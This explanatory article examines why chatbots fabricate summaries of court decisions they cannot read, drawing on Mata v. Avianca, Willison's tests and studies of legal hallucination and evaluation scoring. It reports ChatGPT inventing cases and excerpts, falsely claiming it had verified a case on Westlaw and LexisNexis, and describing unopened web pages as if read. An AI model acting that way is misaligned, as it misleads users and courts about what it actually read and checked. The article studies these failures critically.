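# Why language models invent summaries of court decisions they cannot read

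## What happens when a chatbot is asked about a ruling it has not read

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. People use chatbots to summarise long documents, including court decisions. Sometimes the text of the decision never reaches the model because the user gives only a name, the link does not open, or the uploaded file contains no readable words. The chatbot may still return a fluent summary with parties, facts and an outcome, and that summary may not match any real judgment.

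An *unread ruling* is a court decision whose text the model does not have in front of it, whether or not the case appeared in its training data. A *fabricated summary* reads like an account of such a ruling, but the model has guessed the content. Researchers class this as a form of "hallucination", the general term for fluent output with no basis in fact or in a source. Nobody appears to have measured how often it happens when a real ruling fails to load, so the evidence comes from similar cases, such as rulings that never existed and web pages that never opened.

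### From the prompt to the reply

In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for "a complete summary" of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that ChatGPT had invented a few months earlier for a New York lawyer. His prompt included the citation, 925 F.3d 1339, which gives a volume and page in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts. ChatGPT sometimes produced a realistic fake summary and sometimes apologized and said it "couldn't find any information" about the case.

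The same procedure produced both kinds of reply. The chatbot's software first assembles the *context*, the text available to the model while it answers: standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, the conversation, any uploaded files, and any results from the model's tools. In Willison's test, the context included a request, a case name and a citation, but no text from any court opinion.

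The software cuts the context into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. From them the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If $c$ stands for the context and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is

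$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor on the right has a value whether $c$ contains a forty-page opinion or only its title, and nothing in the loop checks that the ruling is present. A reply that opens with the name of the court and the words "the plaintiff" is likely to continue with a claim and an outcome, while an opening apology is likely to lead to an admission that the text is unavailable. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce either kind of reply.

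Many chatbots can now use tools to look things up. The model requests a web search, a page or a file, the software adds the result to the context, and the model continues writing. The ChatGPT that Willison used had no such tool, so even the better of the two replies he got was slightly false, because it implied that ChatGPT had looked for the case.

Tools can also fail. In a *signalled failure*, the model receives an explicit error. In an *unsignalled failure*, the request appears to succeed but returns unusable content, such as an empty page or garbled text, so the context contains much less evidence that the ruling is missing.

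### What the model has from training

If the ruling is not in the context, the model can base a summary only on the user's words and its training. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The training program compares the model's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. A model trained on plenty of legal writing learns how case summaries read and, for much-discussed decisions, what the courts decided.

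*Post-training* covers the later stages, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and give answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. A model with only pretraining might continue Willison's request with another similar request, since text like that often comes in lists. Post-training makes the model likely to answer the request instead.

A model is *answering from memory* when it has no document in its context and relies only on what training left in its parameters. Such answers can be right. In *Commit or Abstain*, Demir (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on the *holdings* of real US cases, meaning the legal points the courts decided. Given only a case's citation, the strongest of them picked the right holding from five options in about three of four questions, where chance would give one in five. Choosing from a list is much easier than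 writing out a case's facts and reasoning unaided, though. A summary from memory may well be right in outline if the judgment is famous, but a summary of an obscure one may be wrong throughout and read just as smoothly.

If the model were less confident in answers that were more likely to be wrong, the reader would at least know which ones to check. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a perfectly calibrated model is 70 percent confident in each of a set of answers, 70 percent of them are correct.

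### Four ways for the text to be missing

The user's experience is much the same in each of the situations below, but a truthful reply differs from one to the next.

| Situation | What the context holds | What a truthful reply would tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user names a real ruling and the chatbot uses no tool | The name, perhaps a citation | The model has not read the ruling; anything it adds comes from memory and needs checking |
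| The user pastes a link that does not open | The address, perhaps an error message | The page did not open; pasting the text or uploading the file would help |
| The user uploads a file that yields no readable text, such as a scan that the software cannot convert | The file's name and an empty or garbled extract | The file arrived without readable text; the model cannot summarise it in this form |
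| The ruling does not exist | An invented name and citation | Without a search tool: the model cannot confirm that the case exists. With one: the search found no such case |

A real but obscure ruling and an invented one look alike in the model's context, since each is a name and a string of numbers. A model without a search tool therefore has no good reason to declare *Varghese* a fake and can only report that it cannot confirm the case. A lookup settles the question quickly. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, his ruling on the New York lawyer's conduct, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the citation given for *Varghese* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool for such checks on CourtListener, a public database of US case law, and a connector that lets several AI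 assistants search the same records. The lookup confirms that a case exists and shows where to read it, but checking whether the case supports the point at issue still requires reading it.

The truthful replies in the table are all forms of *abstention*, which means saying that one does not know or could not read the source instead of answering. A chatbot that abstains can still help, for example by reporting that a link failed and then offering what it has from memory, as long as it says that is where it came from. A recollection or a guess becomes a fabricated summary when the chatbot presents it as an account of the text.

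*Refusal* is a different behaviour, in which the system declines a request because its developers or operators consider it harmful or forbidden. Demir encountered one by accident when a content filter at the company serving Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the models tested, blocked a passage from a criminal case, the only one blocked out of 5,314. The system had the text but would not process it, whereas a question about an unread ruling is harmless but the text is missing. Replies in both cases can open with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", so counting apologies would not distinguish them.

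### Summaries of pages that did not exist

The clearest early demonstration with links used news articles rather than rulings. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, reported experiments from March 2023, when ChatGPT could not yet open web pages. He gave it made-up addresses for four nonexistent articles on the technology news site Ars Technica and asked it to summarise each one.

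Willison gave ChatGPT a URL whose wording said that Taylor Swift was secretly a panda, and ChatGPT declined to summarize the article, saying that it was fictional. It responded in much the same way to a URL about Swift discovering a new breed of panda. It also declined a third, about Swift arguing for science education in March 2023, saying that the event was in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT returned a full summary, which said that Swift had tweeted in support of science education to mark a science teachers' conference and gave background on her earlier support for the March for Science.

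A chatbot may decline an absurd request without being able to detect a missing page. ChatGPT declined three requests, but none of its replies gave the true reason, which was that it could not open links. Its response depended on whether the words in the address sounded plausible, and when they did, it wrote a summary. Willison admits that the first two replies made him wonder briefly whether OpenAI had added web access after all.

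In another test, ChatGPT came closer to abstaining but still gave a misleading answer. Willison pasted a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could read. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the document and asked for the text or "a publicly accessible link". Pasting the text would have worked, but the link he had given was already public.

When GPT-4 arrived as a preview, Willison tried it on the same 2021 address. It described the nonexistent page as an opinion piece Swift had written for Ars Technica, which differed from the other model's description. But when he asked GPT-4 to list the processors on a page of Microsoft's website, it explained that it had no access to live websites. He could find no pattern in when it would invent a page's contents and when it would explain that it couldn't read the page. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could draw on stored copies of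 pages from its search index, did better. It reported that the article was not available and then offered facts about Swift from other sources.

In August 2024 Willison added a note that ChatGPT had long been able to browse, although other tools might still behave in the old way. The experiments therefore don't describe current versions of ChatGPT when they use the browsing tool. But they show how little a model needs to produce a summary, and that applies to court decisions too. Links to rulings often contain the parties' names, as CourtListener's address for *Mata v. Avianca* does, and a party's name suggests a good deal about the kind of dispute.

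### Mata v. Avianca

*Varghese* came from that case. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage, which sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted legal authority that the airline's bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, that period. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, and he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

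In his findings, Castel reconstructs the exchange from the log that Schwartz filed. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy tolled the period, and ChatGPT discussed the question in general terms without citing a case. When Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up," in Castel's words. Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023) add in *Memorandum of Law*, the brief for Schwartz and his firm, that ChatGPT answered each request for specific support with "Certainly!" and what it described as a brief excerpt, including when Schwartz asked to see *Varghese*.

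Neither Avianca's lawyers nor Judge Castel could find the cases, so in April 2023 Castel ordered copies. According to the brief, Schwartz printed two of the requested decisions from his research service and went back to ChatGPT for the other six. Castel found that everything ChatGPT generated in response was a summary or excerpt rather than a complete opinion. The text of one supposed appeals court ruling, *Miller v. United Airlines*, was only two introductory paragraphs.

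The *Varghese* text had a docket number, a panel of real judges and a passable judicial tone, but reading it reveals contradictions and errors. It opens as a claim by Susan Varghese for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The plaintiff's bankruptcy falls under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code in one place and Chapter 13 in another. One of the three judges sat on a different appeals court. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. These errors are roughly what one would expect from a model writing token by token with no opinion in its context, since each sentence only has to fit the ones before it and there is no source text to keep the facts consistent.

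Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said yes, and later said that it had double-checked and that the case could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases, though it had no way to check either one. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He based his finding of bad faith on what the lawyers did after others had questioned the cases, not on the original mistake.

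ChatGPT may not have produced these texts as easily as the story suggests. In late May 2023, Willison tried to get it to expand *Varghese* into a full description and found this surprisingly hard to do without obvious warnings in the output. He wondered whether the lawyer had deliberately coaxed ChatGPT into producing the texts to cover his error. But Willison wrote before the full log became public, and he noted that OpenAI might have changed the model since March. Judging by the log, coaxing seems to have been unnecessary, at least for excerpts.

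A warning would not have helped much, because a chatbot can give one and still answer with an invented case. In 2023, a writer for The New Republic repeated the research by asking ChatGPT for cases on tolling under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT's reply began with an accurate notice that it could not browse legal databases and a recommendation to consult a legal professional. It then offered an example, *Emirates Airline v. Erich DeCorte*, supposedly from 2012, which the writer could not find anywhere and which was apparently invented.

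*Mata* concerns court rulings that never existed, so it doesn't show what the same chatbot would have done if given a broken link to a real decision.

### What the courts have counted

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of hallucinations in legal filings. According to Demir, Charlotin's public database listed 2,203 court matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 as of 23 November. Most involve people representing themselves, Hicks reports, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

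Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that his count includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained an allegation. He is counting detected court filings, not chatbot answers, and a single filing can contain many errors of several kinds. For example, his entry for *Mata* records ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law.

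The database covers other errors besides invented summaries. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. A model may have described a ruling it had not read, or a model or lawyer may have misread a ruling that was available. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which the judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had used Claude to write the brief. After a clerk caught false quotations in a first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. It is unclear from the article whether Claude ever had the rulings in its context.

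The number of cases has been falling lately. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, but these counts are weak evidence for that. He adds decisions as he finds them, so the latest quarters may still grow, and lawyers may have learned to check whether a case exists before they cite it. Demir also cites tests of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline.

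Charlotin thinks the total is not large, "all things considered", which seems fair for litigation. But nobody can calculate from the database how often chatbots invent summaries of rulings, because nobody knows how many summaries people request. A fabricated summary is counted only if someone relies on it in a filing, a court notices and says so in a decision, and the decision reaches Charlotin. A tenant who decides not to sue because of a chatbot's answer about a judgment will never appear in the database.

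## Why training teaches the form of a case summary but not the facts of an obscure case

Most summaries of court decisions follow the same plan. They name the parties, explain how the case reached the court, state the legal issue, give the holding and set out the reasoning. A large training corpus contains many examples of this plan, often with similar wording, such as a plaintiff who "appeals from" an order or a court that "affirms". But no rule of law or language determines the facts of a particular case, such as that Roberto Mata hurt his knee on a serving cart and not on a loose armrest, so a model can reliably get them right only if its training text mentioned them.

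*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes *systematic* facts, which follow from underlying rules, from *arbitrary* facts, which a model has to learn from observation. It gives the publication year of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact, since no rule required the novel to come out in 1977. Court decisions contain both kinds. The *U.S. Reports* prints only US Supreme Court decisions, and a model that has learned this can apply it to a case it has never seen. The date of the decision and what happened to the injured party are arbitrary.

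According to the statistical explanation, pretraining teaches a model the patterns common to case summaries, but many of the facts it generates that follow no pattern are guesses, written in equally fluent prose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument and proves that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Its main example is people's birthdays, so applying the result to court rulings is an extension.

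### Writing true text is at least as hard as recognising it

The proof by Kalai and colleagues compares writing a text with classifying a text as valid or invalid. A language model can be used for both, because it assigns a probability to every possible text, and anyone can classify texts by accepting those with a probability above some cutoff and rejecting the rest. If true and false statements about obscure rulings look alike, this method will often misclassify them. The proof shows that the model must then also write false statements, at a rate tied to the rate of misclassification.

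Their result concerns a *base model*, meaning a model that has been through pretraining only. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones, with $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ for the number of texts in each. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ and contains no errors. The base model has its own distribution $\hat p$, so $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that it writes the text $x$. The inequality is

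$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

On the left, $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong verdicts in an "Is-It-Valid" test, in which half the items are valid texts drawn from $p$ and half are false texts drawn uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. The verdict on a text $x$ is "valid" whenever $\hat p(x)$ exceeds the cutoff $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

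Suppose the verdict wrongly accepts a fraction $a$ of the false texts. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at least a fraction $a$ of what the model writes. Suppose the verdict also wrongly rejects a fraction $b$ of the valid texts. Then a fraction $b$ of the training distribution lies below the cutoff, and the model must place the same fraction of its output there, give or take $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output is valid, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest is false. Adding the two amounts of false output gives $\text{err}\ge a+b-|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|-\delta$. Each kind of text makes up half the test, so $a+b$ is twice the rate of wrong verdicts.

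The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A case summary can go wrong in far more ways. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ down because it lowers the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text, and if the model had too much or too little probability above the cutoff, rescaling that probability would lower the average further. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and matched it less closely afterwards.

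If nothing distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, classifying them is no better than guessing. Then $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half and the lower bound on $\text{err}$ is close to one, so nearly everything the base model writes on the subject is false. The remaining question is how much of the law is like this for a given model.

### Facts that appear once in training

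*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

Facts that appear only once in the corpus matter because they indicate how many facts it left out. If we shuffled every mention of a ruling in the corpus, the last one would concern a ruling that none of the others covers only if that ruling appeared just once. Any mention is equally likely to end up last, so the chance of this is the share of mentions whose ruling appears only once. That share is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention, from outside the corpus, would concern a ruling that wasn't in the corpus. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

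The 2025 paper extends the bound to questions and answers. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $r$ the "singleton rate", or share of examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; r - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $m$ is the number of wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest.

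Here is an example with invented numbers. A corpus contains 100 million statements that give the day of the year on which a court decided some case. Of these, 75 million concern cases that come up repeatedly and 25 million concern cases that come up once, so $r$ is 0.25. Each question has 364 wrong answers, which makes the second term about 0.005. The third term is about 0.015. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the bound is

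$$0.25-0.005-0.015-0.01=0.22 .$$

A base model trained on this corpus will give the wrong date at least 22 percent of the time if people ask about cases as often as the corpus mentions them. The guarantee would be much weaker if the corpus had one million statements, because the third term alone would be almost 0.12.

The bound also can't be improved much. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that memorises every fact in its training data and makes up the rest at random, at rates chosen to keep it calibrated. Its error rate is close to the share of facts that appeared only once in the data, which would be about 25 percent in the example. All of its errors concern cases missing from the data, and it is right about the cases that appeared once. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model will be wrong about any particular ruling that appeared once.

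Real models are worse at memorising than the example suggests. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, point out that a model with finitely many parameters has to compress what it reads, and first loses arbitrary details such as specific dates. The choice of cases also raises the error rate, because few lawyers need a chatbot to tell them what the most famous decisions held. If most requests concern little-discussed rulings, the error rate on those requests will be well above the rate for the corpus as a whole.

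The exact percentages are not very reliable. In their empirical study, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the coefficients varied a good deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they relied on the qualitative relationship between facts seen once, miscalibration and false output. The argument about rulings needs only the direction of the effect.

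### Why the invented details are generic

Fabricated summaries tend to be bland and believable rather than nonsensical, and the same training explains this too. When the context doesn't identify a ruling the model has learned about, the best available prediction is whatever is usual for rulings of that kind. Training rewards the model for assigning each version of the ruling a probability equal to its frequency.

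Kalai and colleagues give an example from outside the law. They asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered with "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, with Harvard and 2005 as the university and year. Llama gave one about algorithms for learning and playing games, with MIT and 2007. All three titles are wrong, though each would suit a dissertation in his field.

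Suppose a case's name and citation reveal that a US federal appeals court decided a dispute between an employee and a company, and the model has no other information about the case. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Element of the summary | Commonest version in such rulings | Share of rulings where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Who appealed | The employee | 80% |
| Outcome | The court affirmed | 70% |
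| Decision under appeal | Judgment for the company without a trial | 50% |
| Main issue | Whether the company's stated reason was a pretext | 40% |
| Main ground | Too little evidence of pretext | 30% |

If the model always writes the commonest version, it gets 2.7 of the five elements right on average. If the elements are independent of one another, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.8\times0.7\times0.5\times0.4\times0.3\approx0.034,$$

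or about one summary in thirty. In real cases the elements go together to some extent, which raises the figure, but it can't exceed the 30 percent for the hardest element. Arbitrary details bring it down much faster. Add the name of the judge, guessed from a court of twelve, and the day of the decision, guessed from 365, and about one summary in 130,000 is right throughout.

Someone who checks only the outcome of such a summary will find it correct seven times in ten, and may reasonably conclude that the chatbot read the ruling. Kalai and colleagues count a reply with any falsehood as an error, so by their definition nearly all of these summaries are errors. They add that degrees of error would be a natural measure for long answers. Both measures are useful, since a summary with the right outcome and the wrong reasoning is still worthless as legal authority.

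The example assumes that the software always picks the most likely wording. If it samples instead, the model writes "affirmed" only 70 percent of the time and, with two possible outcomes, is right in 58 percent of cases. Sampling also makes the details vary from one answer to the next.

### The test on real federal cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) published what they call the first systematic evidence of such errors in law. They drew 5,000 published decisions from each of the three levels of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where cases begin. They questioned four models about these decisions, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The prompts gave a case's name and usually its citation, but never the opinion itself or a file or link to it. All four models are from 2023, so the results are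 now out of date.

The researchers set fourteen tasks. Some need only what is printed at the top of a decision, such as the court and the author. Others need the content, such as a quotation or whether the court affirmed. The hardest ask for the facts, the legal question or the holding. For nine tasks, the researchers had an answer key built from legal databases. They had no key for the other five, including the holding, so they asked each question twice with random sampling switched on and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, but a model that repeats the same mistake passes this check, so the resulting error rates are minimums. These five tasks also used smaller samples, of 100 cases per court level. The later version of *Large Legal Fictions* reports more than 800,000 queries in total.

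On the tasks with an answer key, GPT-4 was wrong 58 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent, PaLM 2 72 percent and Llama 2 88 percent. The often-quoted error rate of at least 75 percent on holdings comes from *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a post by the same researchers on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The post covered only the other three models. Their article, which includes GPT-4, gives a rate of at least 63 percent.

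The pattern across tasks is more informative than the averages. These are GPT-4's error rates on four of the questions:

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the factual background? | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 71% |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

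The first row shows zero errors because the court is a systematic fact there: a citation to the *U.S. Reports* always means the Supreme Court. A citation to the *Federal Reporter* leaves 13 possible courts and one to the *Federal Supplement* leaves 94, and errors rise with the number of possibilities. The author of an opinion is close to an arbitrary fact, and GPT-4 did badly at naming the author even for Supreme Court cases.

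The wrong answers were also generic, as the argument predicts. When asked who wrote Supreme Court opinions, the models named a small group of justices far too often. Llama 2's answers were skewed towards Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2's towards John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. On questions about whether a court had affirmed or reversed, several error rates were exactly 50.0 percent with a standard error of zero. Some of these models may have given the same answer every time, which would produce that figure if the score weighted affirmances and reversals equally.

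Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of Supreme Court decisions by their position in the network of citations between cases. Models' error rates fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Stanford HAI suggests that some cases appear more in the training data because people cite and discuss them more. In Marketplace's *AI can't handle the truth when it comes to the law*, Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, also attributes much of the pattern to the volume of training data.

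This fits the argument about facts seen once but doesn't directly confirm it, because the researchers used how often courts cite a case as a stand-in for how often it appears in a training corpus. Some results also fit the argument poorly. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Errors on the tasks with an answer key rose steadily from the Supreme Court down to the district courts, but GPT-4's error rate on holdings was slightly lower for district courts than for appeals courts. With 100 cases in each group, that difference could be chance.

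The study also shows that the form of a question can readily prompt an answer even when its premise is false. When researchers asked about a dissent that the named judge never wrote, GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 84 percent of appeals court cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but largely because it rejected nearly every premise, sometimes by denying that a real case or justice existed. All four models were overconfident overall. GPT-4 was the most accurate but less well calibrated than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, so its confidence was a less reliable sign of whether an answer was wrong.

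Demir's 2026 results on holdings suggest that newer models store more of the law in their parameters. Fewer rulings are now too obscure for models to recall, but some always will be, because courts keep issuing decisions that hardly anyone discusses.

### Why a finished chatbot need not guess

Everything proved so far concerns base models, and some of those never err. Kalai and colleagues mention one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that only recites its error-free training text. Both avoid falsehood by failing to match the distribution of ordinary text, which is the goal of pretraining. A base model that meets this goal will say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. The phrase is rare in case summaries because the people who publish them have usually read the case.

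Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, not for finished chatbots. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. By their inequality, a language model that never errs must have a large $\delta$, so it can't be calibrated in the way pretraining encourages. Post-training can give up that calibration to reduce errors.

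Dahl and colleagues' tables hint that chatbots were already declining some legal questions in 2023. GPT-3.5 had a recorded error rate of zero when asked directly for a quotation from an appeals court ruling, but 100 percent when the prompt began with three examples of answered questions. The examples are very unlikely to have removed an ability to quote the rulings correctly. Most likely, the model declined to quote until the examples led it to answer, although the article describes abstentions as generally rare.

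The theorem also doesn't fully explain why models summarise rulings they haven't read. What a court decided in an obscure case is an arbitrary fact that a model cannot work out by reasoning, but whether the text of the decision is in the context can be determined from the context itself. A model could get the facts of every obscure case wrong and still report correctly that it has no ruling to summarise. The pretraining argument therefore explains why a model can so easily produce a plausible false summary, but not why a chatbot would offer one.

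Some researchers hold that no improvement in training could ever eliminate such errors. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), whom Dahl and colleagues quote, call hallucination "inevitable for any computable LLM", whatever its design or training data. To prove this, Mohsin and colleagues list all possible models as $h_0, h_1, h_2,\dots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$. They then define the true answer to question $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ says, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. A related proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, conclude that if such errors are inevitable, developers should aim to manage and disclose them.

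Kalai and colleagues reply with their database-and-calculator system, which is computable and never states a falsehood. Both sides can be right because they count different things as failures. In their proof, Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". On the halting problem, they concede that a model that declines to answer is merely incomplete. So the theorem rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that abstains when it should.

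The proof also depends on a "truth" constructed to defeat each model in turn, and nothing suggests that court decisions are like that. Anyone with the judgment in front of them can summarise it. For an unread ruling, the claim that hallucination is unavoidable therefore adds little to the statistical argument, which already implies that a model will often be wrong if it answers. To explain why finished chatbots answer anyway, Kalai and colleagues turn from pretraining to how developers grade their models.

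## Why guessing is rewarded more than admitting ignorance

Post-training could teach a chatbot to admit that it has no ruling to summarise, either by showing it examples of that reply or by scoring the reply above an invented summary. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, lists earlier training methods of both kinds. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models keep guessing because developers mostly judge them by tests on which "I don't know" earns nothing. On such a test, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure, just as a student scores higher by filling in every blank.

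Models may guess even when the prompt asks for an answer only if they know it. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know", and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### What a one-in-five guess is worth

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of naming the right ground for an unread ruling. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the expected score for guessing is

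$$0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0=0.2 ,$$

and the score for abstaining is zero. Over a hundred such questions, a model that guesses earns about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements. A model that abstains earns nothing and makes none.

The result holds for any chance of being right above zero, not just 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong and abstaining earns no credit, abstaining is never the best reply, however unsure the model is. One of a finite number of possible replies must be right, so at least one has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true even of a guess at the date of a decision that has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

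Their remedy is to charge for errors. The examiner picks a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer then costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer still earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$, and the same guess has an expected score of

$$0.2\times 1-0.8\times 3=-2.2 .$$

For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

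$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff p(1-t)>(1-p)t \iff p>t .$$

Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds $t$. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for $t=0.75$ as 2. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3. It also describes an equivalent rule, in which errors carry no penalty but abstaining earns $t$ points. If a blank earns 75 percent of the marks, answering gives a higher expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent sure.

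Some human exams work this way. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and the instructions include this rule. For legal work the threshold should probably be high. If a false account of a judgment would do a lawyer 19 times as much harm as a true one would do good, the penalty is 19 and $t$ is 0.95. A model answering from memory about an obscure case would seldom have a 95% chance of being right.

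### From the scoring rule to the model

Scoring affects a chatbot through training and through developers' decisions about which version to release; the chatbot doesn't calculate its expected score before it replies. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question, and the training program scores them and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Suppose the model writes ten replies to a question about a ruling it hasn't read. Five abstain and five guess, and one of the guesses is right.

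| Reply | Number | Right-or-wrong score | Compared with the average of 0.1 | Score with a penalty of 3 | Compared with the average of −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | 1 | +2.1 |
| Wrong guess | 4 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 | −1.9 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +1.1 |

With right-or-wrong scoring, the training program reinforces only the lucky guess and makes "I don't know" and wrong guesses less likely by the same amount. With the penalty for wrong answers, it reinforces every "I don't know", and the penalties for wrong guesses far outweigh the reward for the right one. The model may also learn the answer to this question. That won't help with the next obscure case, but the tendency to answer will probably carry over to it.

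The *Nature* paper shows how scoring can affect the choice between finished models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, none of them about reading a court ruling. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent and wrong on 20.8 percent, because it declined to answer 63.2 percent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, but deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

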